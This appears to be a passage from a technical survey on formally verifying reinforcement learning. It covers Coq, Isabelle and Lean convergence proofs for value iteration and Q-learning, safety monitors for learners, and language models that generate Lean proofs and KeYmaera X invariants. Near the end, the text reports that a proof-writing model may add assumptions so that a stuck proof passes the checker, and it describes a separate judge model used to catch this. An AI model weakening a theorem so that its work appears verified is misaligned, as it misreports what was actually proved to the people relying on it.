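A short dL proof showed that each round of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of 0.9 for the train that is either late or on time. Vajjha and colleagues prove the corresponding result in Coq for every finite decision process. They measure the distance between two lists of values by the largest difference in any state. A round of value iteration averages over the possible next states, multiplies by the discount factor γ, and takes the maximum over the actions. Averages and maxima never increase the largest difference, so each round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance by at least the factor γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Coq users had already formalised, repeating a contraction converges from any starting point to the only list of values that it leaves unchanged.

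The Coq proof shows that these values, 8 and 10 for the train, are the highest expected rewards, which the dL formula did not show. It uses a rule called contraction coinduction, which applies to contractions for which larger inputs never give smaller outputs. If applying such a contraction once does not lower any value in a list, then no value in that list exceeds the corresponding value at the fixed point.

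The policy that always coasts when the train is late has values of 5 for late and about 7.5 for on time. A round of value iteration raises the 5 to about 5.5 and leaves the 7.5 unchanged, so by the rule this policy cannot earn more than the fixed point's values of 8 and 10. The same holds for any other policy, because value iteration uses the best action's value in each state, which is at least as high as the value of the policy's action. The policy that always picks the best action according to the fixed point's values achieves them. Stating and proving this last fact takes 15 lines in Coq, about as many as in English.

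Vajjha and colleagues also cover policy iteration, which computes the values of a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. For the train that always coasts when late, accelerating is worth about 5.5 and coasting is worth 5, so the policy switches to accelerating. The new policy's values are 8 and 10, and coasting would be worth only 7.7, so the algorithm stops.

Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, proved similar results using matrices, with a policy's values as the solution of a system of linear equations. For the train that accelerates when late, the equations are V1 = −0.1 + 0.45·(V1 + V2) and V2 = 1.9 + 0.45·(V1 + V2), which again give 8 and 10. They proved that value iteration finds a policy within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, and that policy iteration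 finds an exactly optimal one. They also found and fixed weaknesses in the pen-and-paper proof they followed.

Isabelle already had a formal theory of Markov decision processes, but it did not include general rewards. It also allowed invalid states, so every theorem had to assume that its states were valid. Chevallier and Fleuriot first built on this theory, then wrote their own.

These results are still about planning. In CertRL's worked example, a turtle on a grid of 25 squares moves in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the algorithm receives that probability as an input. A learning algorithm would have to discover the probability by moving the turtle around.

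### Learning from samples

Suppose the train's software estimates how often accelerating makes up a delay, and the true frequency is 0.5. Each attempt gives y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure, and the software updates its estimate x by the rule x := x + η·(y − x), where η is the step size. With a constant step size of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to 0 or 1 after every attempt and never settles. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the estimate settles too early. Half of the initial error remains on average, so an estimate that starts at 0 ends up at an average of 0.25. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, x is the average of all attempts, which converges to 0.5 with probability 1.

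The usual conditions on the step sizes rule out both failures. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimate can move away from any starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. Algorithms of this type, including Q-learning, are called stochastic approximation algorithms.

Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, proved a general convergence theorem of this kind in Coq, which Aryeh Dvoretzky had first proved in 1956. It concerns a sequence of random numbers

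```
Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Wₙ
```

where Tₙ is the part of the next value that the history determines, and Wₙ is noise. The noise must average to zero given the history, and its variances must have a finite total. There must also be a target x* such that, always,

```
|Tₙ − x*|  ≤  max( aₙ, (1 + bₙ)·|Xₙ − x*| − cₙ )
```

The number cₙ is the progress made in step n, and the sum of all cₙ must be infinite. The terms bₙ allow the error to grow occasionally, but their sum must be finite. The remaining error aₙ must shrink to zero. Under these conditions, Xₙ converges to x* with probability 1.

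Vajjha and colleagues had to build a library of probability theory for this proof. They found that Dvoretzky's own later version of the theorem contains an assumption the proof never uses. Their result is about a single sequence of numbers, and they did not apply it to a Q-table. In a thesis defended the same year, *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control*, Vajjha (2022) wrote that a formal convergence proof was still missing for any concrete algorithm that learns without a known model, and planned to supply one for Q-learning.

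Mark Chevallier proved Dvoretzky's theorem in Isabelle in 2024 and thought a proof for Q-learning was close. Zhang disagrees because of how step sizes are assigned. Some early versions of Q-learning count the visits to each table entry, so an entry's first correction uses the first step size, however late it comes. Most people now use one time counter for the whole table, so if the train first accelerates in minute 3,000,000, the corresponding entry starts with a tiny step size. A proof then has to show that the step sizes each entry receives still add up to infinity with probability 1. This requires a probability measure on infinite runs, which Chevallier's development does not have.

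### Q-learning in Lean

Zhang's Lean proof of 2025 closed this gap. It was the first formal proof that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge with probability 1 when the data come from one continuing run. For Q-learning, it assumes that

- there are finitely many states and actions,
- the learner follows a fixed policy while it trains, and this policy can lead from any state and action to any other without being locked into a regular cycle,
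- the step size at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

For the late-or-on-time train, a driver who chooses between coasting and accelerating by coin toss meets the proof's condition on the policy. The ε-greedy rule does not, because it depends on the table and so changes during training. Zhang lists Q-learning with a changing policy among the harder extensions. The proof also excludes the constant step sizes that many people use. With ν = 0.8, the step size falls from about 0.57 to 0.004 after a thousand steps.

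The usual convergence proof replaces the learner's noisy updates with a differential equation for their average, and shows that the learner follows the equation's solutions more and more closely as the steps shrink. This equation describes the table entries, not the train. Zhang avoided the method because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains very few results about differential equations and control. Such proofs are also easy to get wrong on paper. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed article whose main convergence result turned out to be entirely wrong, and a well-established textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first.

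The Lean proof uses the theorem of Robbins and Siegmund instead. It summarises the table's error in one number z ≥ 0 and shows that, after a step of size η, the expected value of z is at most

```
(1 − k·η)·z + C·η²
```

for some positive constants k and C. With step sizes that meet the usual conditions, z then converges to 0 with probability 1. The obvious choice for z, the largest error of any entry, doesn't work because it isn't a smooth function of the table. Zhang raises the errors to a high power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, which comes close to the largest error when p is large, and then uses half the square of the result. For the late train with the coin-tossing driver, p = 33 is high enough. This driver uses each of the three table entries in a third of all steps, so a full average update shrinks the largest error only by a factor of 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.967, and the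 proof needs 0.967 · 3^(1/p) to be below 1.

Successive states in one run also depend on each other, since a late train is likely to still be late a minute later. The proof therefore compares the table only at selected times, far enough apart for the data in between to reflect long-run frequencies. This technique requires ν to exceed 2/3. For independent samples, Zhang proves convergence for all step sizes that meet the usual conditions.

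The project took Zhang, who had never used Lean before, three months of part-time work. Zhang used Gemini and ChatGPT as tutors and also had them search Mathlib and prove small lemmas. The hardest part was a formula for the expected next update given the history, which a person would write down without comment. That formula took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project.

None of this covers the deep learners in the monitoring experiments. Linear temporal-difference learning replaces the table with weights, but it only evaluates a given policy. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, every update changes the policy that produces the next data, and Zhang expects proofs for these methods to need major changes to the framework. Vajjha and colleagues suggest another route towards deep learning, starting from CertiGrad, a Lean proof that certain randomly sampled gradients are correct on average.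 In September 2026, *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) reviewed earlier formalisations in this area, and the only convergence proof for reinforcement learning it listed was Zhang's.

### One theorem for safety and learning

In 2020, Vajjha and colleagues planned to combine their proofs with Justified Speculative Control and VeriPhy to produce an end-to-end proof that a constrained learner converges safely. VeriPhy produces controller software from verified hybrid models, and Platzer describes the resulting programs as formally verified "in a chain of theorem provers". None of the later formalisations described here contains such an end-to-end proof. The convergence theorem for Q-learning that it needs was formalised only in 2025, in Lean instead of Coq.

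A general proof assistant could at least state the combined result. Let ω be a complete record of everything that happens by chance in an infinite run. Write xₙ(ω) for the train's position after n cycles, Qₙ(ω) for its table, and Q* for the best values that any safe policy can achieve. The theorem would be

```
( ∀ω ∀n  xₙ(ω) ≤ e )   ∧   P{ ω : Qₙ(ω) → Q* } = 1
```

A dL proof could establish the first half, which covers every run. A convergence proof could build on the pen-and-paper argument by Hunt and colleagues, who treat the monitor as part of a changed environment and apply existing convergence theorems to that environment.

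Zhang's theorem would not apply to this train, because it requires finitely many states, and position and speed are real numbers. Dividing the track into cells gives a finite table, but the cells are not the states of a Markov decision process, because the cell alone does not determine the probabilities. A train near the end of a cell is more likely to enter the next one than a train at the beginning. The theorem also requires the train to keep returning to every state and action, but a guarded train that has stopped at e stays there forever. The model would have to include what happens next, such as a new journey with a new e.

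The proof would also have to cover the code. Vajjha and colleagues note that practical implementations often use matrix operations for speed, which would need their own correctness proofs. Rounding is another problem, because convergence relies on ever smaller corrections. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 8 are about a millionth apart, and the computer loses any correction smaller than half that gap. With ν = 0.8 and a prediction error of 1, an entry just above 8 stops changing after about 80 million steps. This would hardly matter for a real train, but the theorem assumes exact numbers, so it would no longer apply to the program.

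### Hybrid systems inside proof assistants

One way to cover both the learning algorithm and the hybrid system in a single proof is to define hybrid programs inside a general proof assistant. Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues did this in *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024), using a proof assistant that NASA also uses. Their system, Plaidypvs, proves the axioms of dL from the semantics of hybrid programs, whereas KeYmaera X takes them as given. Users can do ordinary dL proofs in PVS and draw on NASA's library of more than 38,000 lemmas.

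Plaidypvs also removes some of the obstacles to writing a learner as a hybrid program. It numbers its variables, and an expression can be any function of the state that PVS can define, so an expression could read the table entry whose number is stored in c. The number of variables can be a parameter, so in principle one program and one proof could cover Q-tables of every size. Slagel and colleagues suggest this feature for systems with an unknown number of participants, but do not apply it to learning. Their hybrid programs have the same meaning as in dL, so the probabilities of a learner's runs would need separate definitions in PVS.

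*Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents IsaVODEs, a framework for hybrid systems that can certify that a differential equation has a unique solution and supports reasoning about invariants. Isabelle therefore has formalizations of hybrid systems, decision processes with rewards, and Dvoretzky's theorem. That may make it the easiest proof assistant in which to attempt a combined proof, although somebody would first have to finish the Q-learning proof there or redo Zhang's work.

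### Proofs written by language models

The amount of work may soon matter less, but in November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not have completed the Lean project alone or with little help. They were good at proving statements already in formal language, but could not reliably translate theorems from ordinary language or design an extensible framework. Zhang pointed out that even an AI agent that had formalised the strong prime number theorem relied on an 83-page plan written by humans.

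Ten months later, Wang and colleagues reported that their system ProofLoom does both tasks in the neighbouring field of optimisation. It takes a published algorithm, a theorem about it and the written proof, and its language-model agents produce the definitions, the supporting theory and a complete Lean proof. They used it on 33 algorithms, producing 490,693 lines of Lean with no unproved steps. On 15 of these, human experts rated its faithfulness and completeness at 6.3 to 6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the best of six other systems.

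ProofLoom faced the same kind of difficulty that took Zhang 1,000 lines to handle. A textbook may assume that an algorithm's noise averages to zero at every fixed point, then apply this at a point that depends on earlier noise. ProofLoom's agents find the missing lemma and prove it, so Zhang's judgement is out of date for optimisation algorithms. Reinforcement learning is harder in one respect, because a learner's actions influence the data it receives next. ProofLoom also needs a written proof to start from.

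*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated research system that produced a 7,384-line Lean proof for an accelerated gradient method. Lean checked the proof in 155 seconds.

Language models can also find invariants for KeYmaera X, the step that usually requires an expert. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, GPT-5 proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it, and the model summarises what went wrong before trying again. This loop proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. Without the summaries, it proved two. Each case cost about $6 to $16 in model calls. One was a nuclear coolant system whose proof had taken a human expert three days.

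In one case, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals only at unpredictable times, and between those times the populations follow nonlinear equations. The model found that the department should add just enough animals to reach the point where the two populations balance, because they then stay constant however long it is until the next addition. Its invariant requires each population to lie between its minimum and its balance value.

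The same work also generates control envelopes, and succeeded in four of the five cases with a budget of $10 per case. This may be the most useful result for engineers who want to monitor a learner, because the envelope supplies the guard. But none of the five cases includes a learner, so they provide no evidence that a language model could find an invariant for changing weights.

Making proofs easier to produce does not help with the unguarded train, because its safety claim is false. Convergence with probability 1 holds under Zhang's assumptions, but a language model would still have to prove it in Lean or a similar system rather than in dL.

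A model may also prove the wrong theorem. Adding an assumption often makes a stuck proof succeed, and Lean will accept the result. ProofLoom therefore uses a separate judge to compare each revision with the source. In a test on 43 stuck proofs, removing the judge increased the number of wrong repairs from one to six. The judge is also a language model, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated errors could still shift a theorem away from its source.

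ProofLoom found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the publications behind 22 of its 33 formalisations. One generalisation proof assumes that random noise of a certain size does not reduce the average loss, then applies this assumption to smaller noise. In a counterexample, the loss is 0.4 without noise, rises to about 0.473 with the larger noise, and falls to about 0.382 with the smaller.

Lean could expose this error because checking it required only mathematics. Someone would have to measure the brakes to find a wrong braking rate in the train model, so Lean could not expose that kind of error.
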